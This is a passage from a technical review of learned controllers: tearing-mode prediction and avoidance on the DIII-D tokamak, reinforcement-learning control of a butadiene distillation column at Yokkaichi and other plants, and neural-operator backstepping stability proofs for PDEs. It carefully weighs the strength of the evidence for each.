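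The experiment showed that a policy can keep a learned risk score below a threshold on a real tokamak, and that plasmas under its control can survive in conditions where others disrupted. All but one of the session's shots before the policy took over disrupted, while only two disrupted afterwards.

There were too few shots to show how much of this was due to the policy. If the onset rate is 0.3 per second, a plasma has a 41 per cent chance of getting through three seconds without a tearing mode, and there is a 17 per cent chance that two in a row will. Each threshold also had only one shot in the comparison, so the result at k = 0.2 may have been bad luck and the result at k = 0.7 good luck. The uncontrolled shots came first, and Rothstein (2024) warns that the same experiment can give different results when the machine is in poor condition. The two conventional reference shots also do not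 show whether a fixed pressure target between 1.7 and 2.3 would have done as well.

Seo and colleagues reply that each shot contains many control decisions and so counts as more than one data point. But those decisions share the same plasma and machine state, so they are not independent tests. In a separate check of 1,000 archived states, the policy reduced tearability in 98.6 per cent of the unstable ones, but the response was calculated with the same predictor used to train the policy. The team calls the work a proof of concept.

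### A survival model and a simple rule

In a later DIII-D controller, a network estimates the probability of a tearing mode, and a separate, human-readable rule determines the response.

Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, describe the network, a survival model. Medical researchers use such models to estimate how long patients will live. Here S(t | x) is the chance that a plasma in state x gets through the next t seconds without a tearing mode, so the risk within a horizon h is 1 − S(h | x). In outline, training maximises

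Σ log f(tᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ log S(tᵢ | xᵢ)

The first sum covers records that end in a tearing mode after time tᵢ, and f is the probability density of an onset at that moment. The second covers records that end without one. If a shot stopped after two quiet seconds, the second sum includes the fact that the plasma survived that long, even though we don't know when a mode would have appeared.

The data came from 6,050 DIII-D shots, 1,476 of which had tearing modes. The model's inputs were RTCAKENN's profiles, the heating power and quantities such as plasma shape. The team left out the magnetic fluctuation signals it had used to label tearing modes, to keep the model from relying on them too heavily. It also left out the time since the start of the shot, because some types of plasma tend to tear at particular times.

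Warning time depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose the predicted risk crosses the threshold 1.5 seconds before onset, falls back, and crosses again 0.4 seconds before onset. Farre-Kaga and colleagues would record a warning time of 0.4 seconds, because counting from the first crossing would inflate the result. They also score any warning shorter than 100 milliseconds as a miss, since the actuators could not respond in time. Only 21 of the 1,476 shots had warnings that short. With a threshold of 0.2, the model predicted most tearing modes more than 500 milliseconds ahead, which is longer than the roughly 200 milliseconds needed to redirect the microwaves and change the plasma.

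*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes the response rule. The microwave sources normally drive current over a broad region away from the plasma's centre. When the predicted probability of an instability rises above 10 per cent, the controller aims the first source at the q = 2 surface. Above 20 per cent, it aims the second there too, and so on. A filter smooths the probability so that one bad measurement does not move the mirrors. Operators can change these thresholds without retraining the network, whereas Seo and colleagues had to train a separate policy for each value of k.

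The team tested the system in 11 consecutive shots of a high-performance plasma that tearing modes often limit. In the reference shot, the model gave its warning at 2.3 seconds and the mode appeared at 2.7 seconds. Two more unstable shots followed. The team later repeated the unstable conditions three times with the microwave rule active, and each time the model predicted a tearing mode but none developed. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that the plasma also kept a higher pressure than in an uncontrolled shot whose actuator settings differed only in where the microwaves were aimed.

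The model failed in two shots at a lower plasma current. In those shots, a different type of magnetic mode triggered the tearing mode without first changing the profiles much, so the model's inputs contained little warning. Farre-Kaga and colleagues suggest adding magnetic fluctuation signals to detect such triggers.

They also used Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction among its inputs, to find out what had raised the predicted risk. In the reference shot, a high electron temperature near the centre raised it most, while faster rotation there reduced it. Physicists can use this to check whether the prediction has a plausible basis, but it doesn't establish what caused the plasma's behaviour. Temperature, density and pressure rise and fall together, so the analysis cannot fully separate their contributions.

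A later paper, *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026), describes a network that picks out wave activity in sensor data. In the reference shot, the network flagged activity in the core at 2.0 seconds, before the survival model gave its warning, so the warning may have been early detection of something already under way rather than a prediction. In one of the three controlled shots, the network flagged renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds, after the microwaves had suppressed the mode. This may not matter for the plasma's performance as long as the activity stays small.

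### Edge bursts and waves driven by fast particles

High-confinement plasmas have a steep drop in pressure at the edge, which can collapse in bursts that throw heat and particles at the wall. Some DIII-D plasmas avoid regular bursts but still have occasional ones that physicists cannot yet explain. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a survival model that estimates the risk of these occasional bursts from measurements of turbulence, density, temperature and light from the edge. Its median warning time is about 100 milliseconds, so it runs every 2 milliseconds. It passes the estimated risk to a separate controller and does not command any actuators.

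On KSTAR and DIII-D, researchers have also used an adaptive controller to suppress regular bursts at the plasma's edge. Extra coils apply a small magnetic field that varies around the ring. A strong field stops the bursts but also weakens confinement, so the controller strengthens the field when bursts occur and reduces it when they don't. The reported drawback is that several bursts must occur before the controller finds a setting that works. That may be acceptable on a research machine, but not on one whose wall cannot withstand the bursts. A reliable predictor could remove the need for those first bursts.

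Fast particles from the heating beams can drive another kind of wave, called an Alfvén eigenmode. Here the network does not forecast anything. It detects five types of these waves from microwave emission, and a simple rule adjusts the beam power:

ΔP = K × (target amplitude − detected amplitude)

If the waves are stronger than the target, the beams deliver less power and therefore fewer fast particles. The team tested this during the early part of a DIII-D shot, when these waves are common. Reacting to a wave that already exists is reasonable here because the beams can respond within about 5 milliseconds.

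### What an alarm is worth

A detector can have good accuracy figures and still be wrong in half of its alarms. Suppose that 5 per cent of time windows precede an instability, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of quiet windows. In 1,000 windows:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Instability follows (50 windows) | 45 | 5 |
| No instability (950 windows) | 47.5 | 902.5 |

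Only 45 of the 92.5 alarms (49 per cent) are correct, because quiet windows are so common that even a small error rate among them produces about as many false alarms as there are true ones.

Benjamin and colleagues report that the DIII-D survival model caught 90 per cent of tearing modes with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. If both rates apply to whole shots, about 59 per cent of its alarms would be correct in the training archive, where 24 per cent of shots had tearing modes. On a more stable machine, where only 1 per cent of shots had them, about 4 per cent of alarms would be correct.

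Whether that matters depends on what each alarm sets off. Suppose that the response costs c, that it prevents the instability with probability e, and that an instability costs M. Acting is worthwhile when the predicted probability p satisfies

p > c / (eM)

Suppose an instability would cause a loss, M, of 20 units. If redirecting a microwave source loses 1 unit and works half the time, the threshold for acting is 10 per cent. If ending the shot loses 10 units but always works, the threshold is 50 per cent. Low thresholds like those on DIII-D make sense because a false alarm only temporarily diverts some microwave power from its other task. They would make less sense for a response that reduces fusion power or shuts down the plasma. On ITER, where a disruption could damage the machine, M is much larger, which justifies acting on weaker warnings.

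This calculation also requires the probabilities to be accurate. The survival model's AUROC of 0.85 means it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen unstable case than to a randomly chosen stable one about 85 per cent of the time. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model could rank every case correctly and still give a risk of 10 per cent when the true risk is 30 per cent.

Operators can also choose plasmas that rarely tear. In *Root Cause of Disruptive NTMs in DIII-D ITER Baseline Scenario Plasma*, Bardoczi describes long, stable shots in which the inner and outer plasma kept rotating at different speeds. Benjamin and colleagues also favour more work on tearing-free plasmas, partly because a power plant may lack the sensors, beams and microwave systems that the learned controllers on DIII-D rely on.

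### When the predicted event never happens

If an alarm triggers a response and no tearing mode follows, the record of that shot does not show whether the response prevented one or the alarm was false.

For the DIII-D experiment, Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that the model succeeded in nine of 11 shots, or 82 per cent. Those nine include the three controlled shots, in which the model predicted a tearing mode that did not occur. In an ordinary test of a predictor, they would count as false alarms. Excluding them leaves six successes in eight shots, or 75 per cent.

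The microwaves probably prevented those three modes. The same conditions had produced tearing modes earlier in the session, and the predicted risk fell after the microwaves began driving current at q = 2. But if three of the six shots in unstable conditions were going to tear regardless of the controller, those three would all come first by chance one time in 20. And if the true failure rate under control were as high as 63 per cent, three shots in a row would still avoid tearing 5 per cent of the time.

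A research tokamak could settle the question with a randomised trial. The predictor would run in every shot, but after an alarm the software would choose at random whether to let the controller respond. The shots without a response would show how often the alarms were right, and the difference between the groups would show how well the response worked. If control cut the rate of tearing after an alarm from 75 to 25 per cent, roughly 15 to 20 shots in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a smaller benefit would take many more. A power plant could hardly withhold protection, so the evidence has to come from machines that can tolerate some disruptions.

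Successful prevention can also spoil the training data. If engineers add the controlled shots to the archive as ordinary quiet ones, a retrained model may learn that the dangerous profiles before each response were safe. It would then warn less often, and tearing modes would return. With the survival model, engineers can partly correct this by treating each controlled shot's record as ending when the controller acted. The model then learns that the plasma survived until that moment, but not that it would have survived without the controller.

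## Putting a learned controller into service in a chemical plant

A tokamak team that loses a plasma can usually try again the same day. A chemical plant may run for months between shutdowns, so operators have to correct a controller's mistakes while material keeps flowing through the equipment. Before they let a learned policy move a valve, they want to know how it will behave in winter, after maintenance and when the feedstock changes.

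### What the policy has to fit into

Most plants already have a distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers that reads the instruments, runs the control loops and gives operators their displays and alarms. At its lowest level, PID loops hold temperatures, flows and levels at target values, or set points. Many plants add a layer called advanced process control (APC), which uses a model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the set points of the PID loops. MPC is the most common form of APC.

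*Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PID and MPC as arguably the most popular feedback methods in chemical processes. A learned policy therefore has to improve on methods that already work, or do a job that they have failed to do.

Chemical processes also respond slowly, often after a delay. On one distillation column in Japan, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. At that pace, 35 days of control would involve 3,360 adjustments. The policy on TCV issued that many commands in about a third of a second. Engineers at a plant may therefore have to wait weeks to learn whether a policy's choices were good.

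The policy usually runs on a separate computer. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a station that exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a standard for industrial communication. This link can fail, so engineers have to decide in advance what the DCS will do if commands stop arriving.

### Setting targets or moving valves

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, distinguishes three roles for AI in a plant. The AI can position valves directly, enter set points for existing controllers, or suggest set points to an operator.

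The difference between the first two matters most when the policy fails. Suppose a tank receives 10 cubic metres of liquid an hour and its outlet valve releases the same amount. The policy's computer then crashes, and the inflow rises to 10.5 cubic metres an hour. If the policy was positioning the valve, the valve stays where it is and the tank gains 12 cubic metres in a day. If the policy was only choosing the target level, the PID loop still measures the level and opens the valve further.

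A policy that acts through set points can still make unsafe decisions. If it chooses a temperature high enough to start a side reaction, the PID loop will heat the reactor to that temperature.

Shell tested the set-point role in simulation. Singh, Stolte and colleagues, in *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to increase the output of a valuable hydrocarbon from a two-stage system of catalytic reactors. The policy chose 52 inputs, including temperatures, pressures and feed flows. The simulator returned 228 outputs, each with its own limits. In outline, the reward was

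r = P − Σ wᵢ vᵢ

where P is production, vᵢ is the amount by which a solution breaks limit i, and wᵢ is a scaling factor. Suppose the best solution within the limits produces 100 units, and breaking one limit by 2 units raises production to 110. With a scaling factor of 3, the second solution scores 104 and wins. A factor above 5 would prevent this, but engineers rarely know in advance how much extra production a violation would bring. Singh and colleagues ran into this problem. Some solutions that broke limits still earned high rewards, so the team added a filter that kept only solutions within every limit.

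The policy typically found solutions comparable to a conventional optimiser's, and once trained it found them quickly. But the simulator modelled only steady operation, so it could not show whether the reactors would stay within their limits while moving between operating conditions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that RL is better suited to problems in which the plant changes over time, but they chose the simpler problem partly because they had an optimiser to compare with. Bloor and colleagues point out that when a plant settles much faster than economic conditions change, choosing set points becomes a series of separate optimisation problems, which other methods can solve.

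RL can also fill in the numbers in an operating recipe, the list of steps that a plant follows for each batch. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the policy chooses a temperature set point and two PID gains for each phase of a simulated polymerisation. The PID controller still handles moment-to-moment control, and a chemist can read the recipe before using it.

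### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented industrial deployment gave a policy direct control of valves at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures.

The liquid level in the column has to stay steady because fluctuations can harm product quality. The column runs partly on steam and partly on waste heat from other processes. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* notes that the supply of waste heat varies. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature also disturb the column.

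Operators set two key valves by hand because plant staff had tried and failed to automate them with the DCS and APC, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said at a Yokogawa conference that the company had looked for a job like this and left alone the loops where PID or APC already worked. Control Global reported the talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

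The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from the Japanese government. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data and trained the policy there. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the training algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Kernel methods compute their outputs from how similar a new situation is to those in the training data. PTQ contrasts FKDPP with deep learning and reports that FKDPP learned to control simulated processes in about 30 iterations. The best-known example of RL in a chemical plant is therefore not strictly deep learning, although a deep policy could go through the same stages.

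Engineers then ran the policy on past operating records to check whether its commands were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the check on live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with the commands. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy saving unclear, the engineers went back to training. These checks can catch a foolish command, but they cannot show how the column would have responded to commands it did not receive.

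For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The column now responded to the policy's choices, and the operators learned what to expect from the policy. This was still an easier test than full control, because operators could discard any recommendation that looked wrong. The companies have described this stage but did not give the share of recommendations that operators rejected, which would be a useful measure of the policy's quality.

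The policy began setting both valves itself on 17 January 2022 and continued for 35 days. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy and return to the DCS. Sakura reports that nobody had to take over and that the column made no off-specification product. Some operators were nervous, though. A member of the production team recalls several phone calls asking whether it was all right to stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

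### Four years of reported results

According to Sakura, the column has now run under learned control for more than four years, including regular maintenance shutdowns. In the first year, the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. Plant staff report that the policy keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level, and they hope to reach 2 per cent.

The main reported benefit is a 40 per cent cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions. In a footnote to a joint statement with ENEOS, Yokogawa (2023) gives the baseline as the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure applies to this task and not to the whole plant. If the task accounted for a tenth of a plant's steam, the whole plant would use 4 per cent less steam.

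All of these results come from the two companies, and the trade press offers little independent confirmation. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*, for example, attributes its account of the 35-day test to the companies. Without the underlying measurements, outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from the policy rather than from changes in weather, feedstock or production rate.

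The companies' statements also leave some doubt about how well the policy coped with changes to the plant. In 2023, they announced that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's later customer story describes a new, more stable version that went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old version still worked and the team chose to improve it. Most of the first year's results would then come from the new version, so they are weak evidence that the original would have kept working.

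Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated FKDPP policies at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine, then uses steam to recover the amine. Engineers trained the policies in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and about 5 per cent in power use. The evaluation was still under way, and the announcement did not include the trial's length or the baseline for these reductions.

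Other groups have also reported results from working plants. *Controlling partially observed industrial system based on offline reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy that controls a paste thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of a slurry, at a copper mine. The policy was trained on past records and cut the error in the concentration of the settled paste by more than 12 per cent compared with other controllers. A 2025 paper by D. Seo, Kim and colleagues describes a policy that controls the pressure in a 190,000-barrel crude oil distillation unit. This policy was first trained on operators' decisions and then improved through retraining during operation.

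### Experiments on smaller reactors

University researchers have published more detail about smaller plants. In *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to control the pH of an 80-square-metre open reactor near Almería, Spain, where microalgae grow in circulating water. The algae use up dissolved carbon dioxide, which raises the pH, and injecting more of the gas lowers it. Every 10 seconds, the policy set the gas flow between 0 and 10 litres a minute to keep the pH at 8.

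The team used offline RL to train a neural network on four days of data from a PID-type controller. Its inputs included sunlight, temperature, dissolved oxygen, the inflow of fresh liquid, the present pH error and the running sum of past errors. The reward was

r = −log(e² + ε)

where e is the pH error and ε is a very small constant. If the reward were simply −e², reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 would raise it by only 0.0003. With the logarithm, halving the error raises the reward by about 1.4, whether the error started at 0.02 or 0.2. The policy can therefore keep learning from small errors, and a brief large one, such as a jump during sensor calibration, does not dominate the training.

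The policy controlled the reactor for eight days in June 2025 and trained briefly on new data each night. On the fifth day, a long inflow of fresh liquid pushed the pH 0.11 away from its target. Over the last three days, the largest deviation was 0.08. The largest deviation under the PID controller had been 0.27, but on different days and in different weather. The policy's figures also appear to leave out a sensor recalibration and two days of communication failures, during which its commands did not reach the reactor.

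For a direct comparison, the team simulated three days under identical conditions:

| Controller | Accumulated pH error | Accumulated change in gas flow |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 2,339 | 302 |
| Policy without nightly training | 2,277 | 150 |
| Policy with nightly training | 2,162 | 140 |

With nightly training, the policy had 8 per cent less error than the PID controller and varied the gas flow 54 per cent less. The second figure does not measure how much gas the reactor used, so it does not translate directly into a cost saving. The policy also received measurements of sunlight and fresh liquid that the PID controller lacked. Engineers can add such measurements to a PID loop too, which would have made it a stronger baseline.

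Results from laboratory chemical reactors are more limited. In *Q‑Learning-Based Multivariate Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller*, Vegesna, Narayanarao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on a real batch reactor. The policy, a lookup table rather than a neural network, followed a temperature schedule by adjusting the coolant flow and the heater current.

Selvamurugan, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller for a Jacketed Reactor*, controlled a laboratory batch reactor with MPC and used RL to adjust the weights in the MPC cost function. George, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Temperature Control of Lab-Scale Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, trained and compared policies in a reactor model fitted to pilot-plant data. They say practical use still requires reliable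 real-time experiments, among other things.

### A practitioner's forecast

*A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023), a talk at a meeting of American chemical engineers, judged deep reinforcement learning (RL) against the requirements for an industrial controller. These included reaching the target without a lasting offset and nominal stability, meaning that the loop is stable when the plant matches its model. The speaker concluded that deep RL was unlikely to replace PID or MPC but might help to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets, and manage disturbances that affect a whole plant, such as the weather.

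Most later work fits this forecast. The policy at Yokkaichi took over work that people had been doing, including responding to the weather, and did not replace a working PID or MPC loop. The policy for the crude oil unit also started from operators' decisions. Selvamurugan and colleagues used RL to tune MPC. Bloor and colleagues describe other combinations, including networks with a built-in PID structure and a policy that sets economic schedules for a lower-level MPC system.

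The Yokkaichi policy goes beyond the forecast because it moves the valves itself instead of tuning a controller or advising an operator. It is not strictly a counterexample, though, since FKDPP is not deep RL. The algae reactor is a better counterexample, because a deep policy replaced a PID-type loop and held the pH close to its target. But it did so for only eight days, and the loop it replaced had fixed settings on a process whose behaviour changes with the season. A deep policy that displaced well-tuned MPC in routine production would challenge the forecast more strongly, but none of these projects has shown that.

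### How far the evidence goes

Yokkaichi has the longest reported record of the full-scale deployments, but it covers only one column. Sakura reports no model-related problems in four years, and still advises never depending on AI alone. If serious failures occurred at random at a rate of 0.75 a year, or about one every 16 months, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of four years without one, so the record alone cannot rule out that rate.

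Companies have little reason to announce a project that failed. The Yokkaichi team sent unconvincing policies back for more training, but it has not published how many there were or what was wrong with them. A plant that gave up on a controller while operators were still entering its recommendations by hand would probably not announce it. As a result, nobody outside the industry can estimate how often such projects succeed.

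Manual control was a reasonable baseline at Yokkaichi, where APC had already failed. On a unit where MPC works, engineers would need to compare the policy with a freshly tuned MPC controller. They could choose at random which of the two to run each week, so that weather and feedstock affected both alike.

The columns, the gas unit and the thickener all separate materials. A wrong command there can waste steam, spoil the product or damage equipment, but these units lack the main hazard of an exothermic reactor, thermal runaway. Staff at Yokkaichi would like to use the same method on the polymerisation plant downstream, where the reaction gives off heat, but they expect it to be difficult.

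## Proofs that a learned controller stabilises a partial differential equation

Four years of good operation on one distillation column cannot rule out a failure in the fifth year. A mathematical proof, by contrast, covers every starting condition that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. Most of the learned controllers described so far have no such proof. Researchers have proved stability for some plants that obey partial differential equations (PDEs) by using the network to supply only one part of a control law that engineers derived by conventional means.

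### Stability and Lyapunov functions

Let u(x,t) be the plant's departure from its target at position x, on a scale where the plant has length 1. Its overall size is the norm ‖u(t)‖, the square root of ∫u² dx. Vazquez, Auriol and colleagues (2024), in *Backstepping for Partial Differential Equations*, define exponential stability by

‖u(t)‖ ≤ M exp(−at) ‖u(0)‖

Here a is the decay rate and M ≥ 1 is the overshoot coefficient, so a disturbance in a stable plant can grow up to M-fold before it dies away.

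Nobody can check this by solving the PDE for every possible starting state. Engineers instead look for a Lyapunov function V, a single number computed from the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If they can show that

dV/dt ≤ −cV

for some positive c, then V shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct) from any starting state. For dx/dt = −x, the function V = x² works, since dV/dt = −2V. For an unstable PDE with a controller attached, a suitable V is much harder to find.

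### Backstepping

Backstepping avoids this difficulty with a change of variables. The engineer chooses a simple equation known to be stable, called the target system, and looks for a reversible transformation that turns the controlled plant into it. If the transformed state decays, the original state does too.

Bhan, Shi and Krstic (2023), in *Neural Operators for Bypassing Gain and Control Computations in PDE Backstepping*, use a benchmark plant with one input:

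∂u/∂t = ∂u/∂x + b(x) u(0,t), with u(1,t) = U(t)

Material enters at x = 1, where the controller sets U, and reaches the outlet at x = 0 one unit of time later. The value at the outlet feeds back along the whole length with strength b(x). If b is constant and U is zero, disturbances can grow as exp(σt), where

σ = b (1 − exp(−σ))

This equation has a positive solution when b is greater than 1. For b = 2, the solution is σ ≈ 1.59, so a disturbance grows about fivefold per unit of time.

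The new variable is

w(x,t) = u(x,t) − ∫₀ˣ k(x−y) u(y,t) dy

Substituting the plant's equation gives

∂w/∂t = ∂w/∂x + [b(x) + k(x) − ∫₀ˣ b(x−y) k(y) dy] u(0,t)

The unstable feedback disappears if the bracket is zero, which requires

k(x) = −b(x) + ∫₀ˣ b(x−y) k(y) dy

The controller then sets U(t) = ∫₀¹ k(1−y) u(y,t) dy, which makes w zero at the inlet. The initial values of w flow out within one unit of time, and the plant comes to rest. The method's drawback is that the gain function k must be computed.

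For constant b, differentiating the equation for k gives k′ = bk with k(0) = −b, so

k(x) = −b exp(bx)

With b = 2, the gain runs from −2 to −14.8. If u starts at 1 everywhere, the command is U(t) = −(e² − exp(2t)), which starts at −6.4 and reaches zero at t = 1. Meanwhile the outlet value rises from 1 to 7.4. No controller acting at the inlet could prevent that rise, because its correction takes one unit of time to reach the outlet.

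### Learning the gain

If b is known and fixed, an engineer can solve for k once before operation and does not need a network. The network helps when b changes during operation, because the controller then needs a new k each time.

Bhan and colleagues trained a DeepONet, one of the neural operators described earlier, to map the function b to the function k. They first solved the integral equation for 900 wavy functions of the form b(x) = 6 cos(γ arccos x), with γ drawn at random. Training the network, which has about 680,000 parameters, then took one minute. On 100 further functions of the same form, the average relative error was 0.5 per cent. In closed-loop simulations, the plant settled almost completely by t = 1, with a small ripple in the harder of two cases.

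### Why a small error leaves the plant stable

The theorem covers every b that stays between −B and B and does not change too steeply with x. Let ε be the largest error in the learned gain, at any position and for any such b. The closed loop is exponentially stable if

ε < 2 / (e (1 + B))

where e is 2.718. For B = 2 the limit is 0.245.

The proof starts from what the learned gain fails to cancel. With an imperfect k, the bracket above leaves a remainder δ(x), so that

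∂w/∂t = ∂w/∂x + δ(x) w(0,t), with |δ(x)| ≤ (1 + B) ε

The Lyapunov function is

V = ∫₀¹ exp(cx) w² dx

The weight exp(cx) is largest at the inlet, so V falls as a disturbance moves towards the outlet. With an exact gain, dV/dt = −w(0,t)² − cV. The remainder adds a term that could make V grow, but the −w(0,t)² absorbs part of it, and what is left satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −[c − (eᶜ/c)(1 + B)² ε²] V

The bracket is positive if ε is less than c exp(−c/2)/(1 + B). This bound is largest at c = 2, which gives the figure in the theorem.

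A second step shows that a sufficiently accurate network exists. Neural operators can approximate any continuous map as closely as desired over a suitable set of inputs, so Bhan and colleagues proved that the map from b to k is continuous. A small change in b changes k by at most exp(3B) times as much, about 400 times for B = 2. This factor grows quickly with B, which suggests that strongly unstable plants need larger networks and more data.

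For a particular error, the limit can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose b = 2 and the network returns a gain that is too weak by a fraction a at every position. The remainder is then exactly 2a, so w behaves like the original plant with recirculation of 2a instead of 2. The system is therefore stable for errors below 50 per cent, but the theorem covers only errors up to 1.7 per cent because it must hold for the worst possible shape of error. A gain that is 5 per cent too weak no longer brings the plant to rest at t = 1, but the disturbance eventually shrinks by about 97 per cent per unit of time.

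What can be proved depends on which part of the controller the network learns. Bhan and colleagues also trained a network to produce the command U directly from b and u. An error in the gain is multiplied by u, so its effect vanishes as the plant settles, but an error in the command does not shrink in this way. They could therefore prove only that the plant ends up near its target, and only for starting disturbances below a certain size. This network needed 50,000 training examples, and its test error was 3.3 per cent.

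### Reaction and diffusion

Tubular reactors need an equation with diffusion. Krstic, Bhan and Shi (2023), in *Neural Operators of Backstepping Controller and Observer Gain Functions for Reaction-Diffusion PDEs*, extended the method to

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + λ(x) u, with u(0,t) = 0 and u(1,t) = U(t)

The reaction term λu makes a disturbance grow, while diffusion carries it to the ends. With constant λ and no control, the plant is unstable when λ exceeds π², about 9.9. The target system is the same equation without the reaction. The gain now comes from a function of two variables, k(x,y), which itself obeys a PDE:

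∂²k/∂x² − ∂²k/∂y² = λ(y) k, with k(x,0) = 0 and k(x,x) = −½ ∫₀ˣ λ(y) dy

Krstic and colleagues proved that the closed loop is exponentially stable if the network approximates k and certain of its derivatives accurately enough. The trained network had a test error of 3.6 per cent and produced gains about 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver. In simulation it stabilised both test plants.

But the error that the proof allows is far too small to be useful. Putting λ = 10 into its formula gives a limit of roughly exp(−4.9 billion), a decimal with about two billion zeros before the first nonzero digit. The simulations show that the real tolerance is much larger, but the theorem does not prove this. It proves that some sufficiently accurate network would stabilise the plant, but not that the trained one does.

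The basic control law also needs the value of u at every position, but a reactor with a few thermometers measures it at only a few. Krstic and colleagues therefore proved that an observer with a learned gain can recover the whole profile from one measurement at the boundary. A loop that combines a working observer with a working controller may still be unstable, and they left the proof of stability open for the simplest arrangement of sensor and actuator. For another arrangement, they state a theorem but omit the proof because of its length.

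Later work reduces what the network must learn and covers more kinds of plant. *Gain-Only Neural Operators for PDE Backstepping* (2024) proves stability when the network learns only the part of k that appears in the control law. *Operator Learning for Backstepping Control of Parabolic Equations on Time-Varying Domains* (2026) treats plants whose length changes. *Adaptive and Neural Operator Control of Nonlinear Volterra Hyperbolic PDEs* (2026) extends the approach to a class of nonlinear equations. In that design, the network's error enters only at the boundary and vanishes as the plant settles.

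### Coefficients that nobody knows in advance

The theorems so far assume that b or λ is known exactly. This is a strong assumption because the gain depends steeply on the coefficient. The gain at the far end should be −14.8 for b = 2 but −23.4 for b = 2.31. If the engineer designs for b = 2 and the true value is above 2.31, the plant is unstable even if the gain for b = 2 is computed perfectly.

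An adaptive controller estimates the coefficient b from the plant's response while the plant runs, and the network turns each new estimate into a gain. Lamarque, Bhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive neural-operator backstepping control of a benchmark hyperbolic PDE*, proved that this combination brings the transport plant to its target if the network is accurate enough and the estimate does not change too fast. They had to account for an extra source of error, because the network's error changes whenever the estimate does.

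The controller can stabilise the plant even if its estimate of b remains inaccurate. In their simulation, the estimate started at b = 1 everywhere, and the plant diverged for about eight seconds, or eight transit times. That gave the estimator enough information to find a stabilising gain. By ten seconds the disturbance was dying away and the estimate had stopped changing, though it still differed visibly from the true b. A real plant might hit a safety limit during those eight seconds.

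Lamarque and colleagues timed a single gain calculation at several grid sizes:

| Grid intervals | Conventional solver | Network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 s | 0.023 s | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.70 s | 0.024 s | 110 |
| 2,000 | 10.3 s | 0.024 s | 427 |
| 10,000 | 245 s | 0.037 s | 6,642 |

Their closed-loop simulation used the coarsest grid, where the network was less than twice as fast. The larger speedups also seem to depend on a slow baseline, a problem that McGreivy and Hakim found in other fields. Solving the integral equation step by step on N intervals takes about N²/2 multiplications and additions, or 50 million on the finest grid. Efficient code should finish these in well under a second. With 100 intervals there are only 5,000, and a well-written solver would probably beat the network.

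The speed-ups for reaction–diffusion equations are smaller than the 1,000-fold figure given for the approach in general by UC San Diego, where much of this research takes place. *Adaptive control of reaction–diffusion PDEs via neural operator-approximated gain kernels* (Bhan, Shi and Krstic, 2025) reports that the network was slightly slower than a solver on a grid of 20 intervals and 46 times faster on a grid of 200. Simulating one second of the whole control loop was four times faster, taking 73 seconds instead of 297, because the network speeds up only one part of the calculation.

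### Starting reinforcement learning from a proven controller

A backstepping controller can also be a starting point for RL. Wang, Qi and Hu (2025), in *Soft Actor-Critic with Backstepping-Pretrained DeepONet for control of PDEs*, trained a DeepONet on 600,000 examples to imitate backstepping commands. They then built it into an RL policy and its critics, and continued training all the networks together for 100,000 steps.

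In simulations of a transport plant and a reaction–diffusion plant, the resulting policy overshot less and settled faster than backstepping or RL without the head start, but backstepping left a smaller final error. When the team changed the plant's coefficient, the policy also had the lowest final error, though the changes were small (γ from 5.5 to 5.7 and from 9 to 8.5) and the backstepping controller kept its old gain. An adaptive controller would have been a stronger baseline.

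The stability proof does not apply to the final policy, because RL changes the weights of the pretrained network and nothing in the training keeps the result close to the backstepping law. Engineers would have to prove stability again for the final policy, or use it only with separate protection.

### Where the guarantees stop

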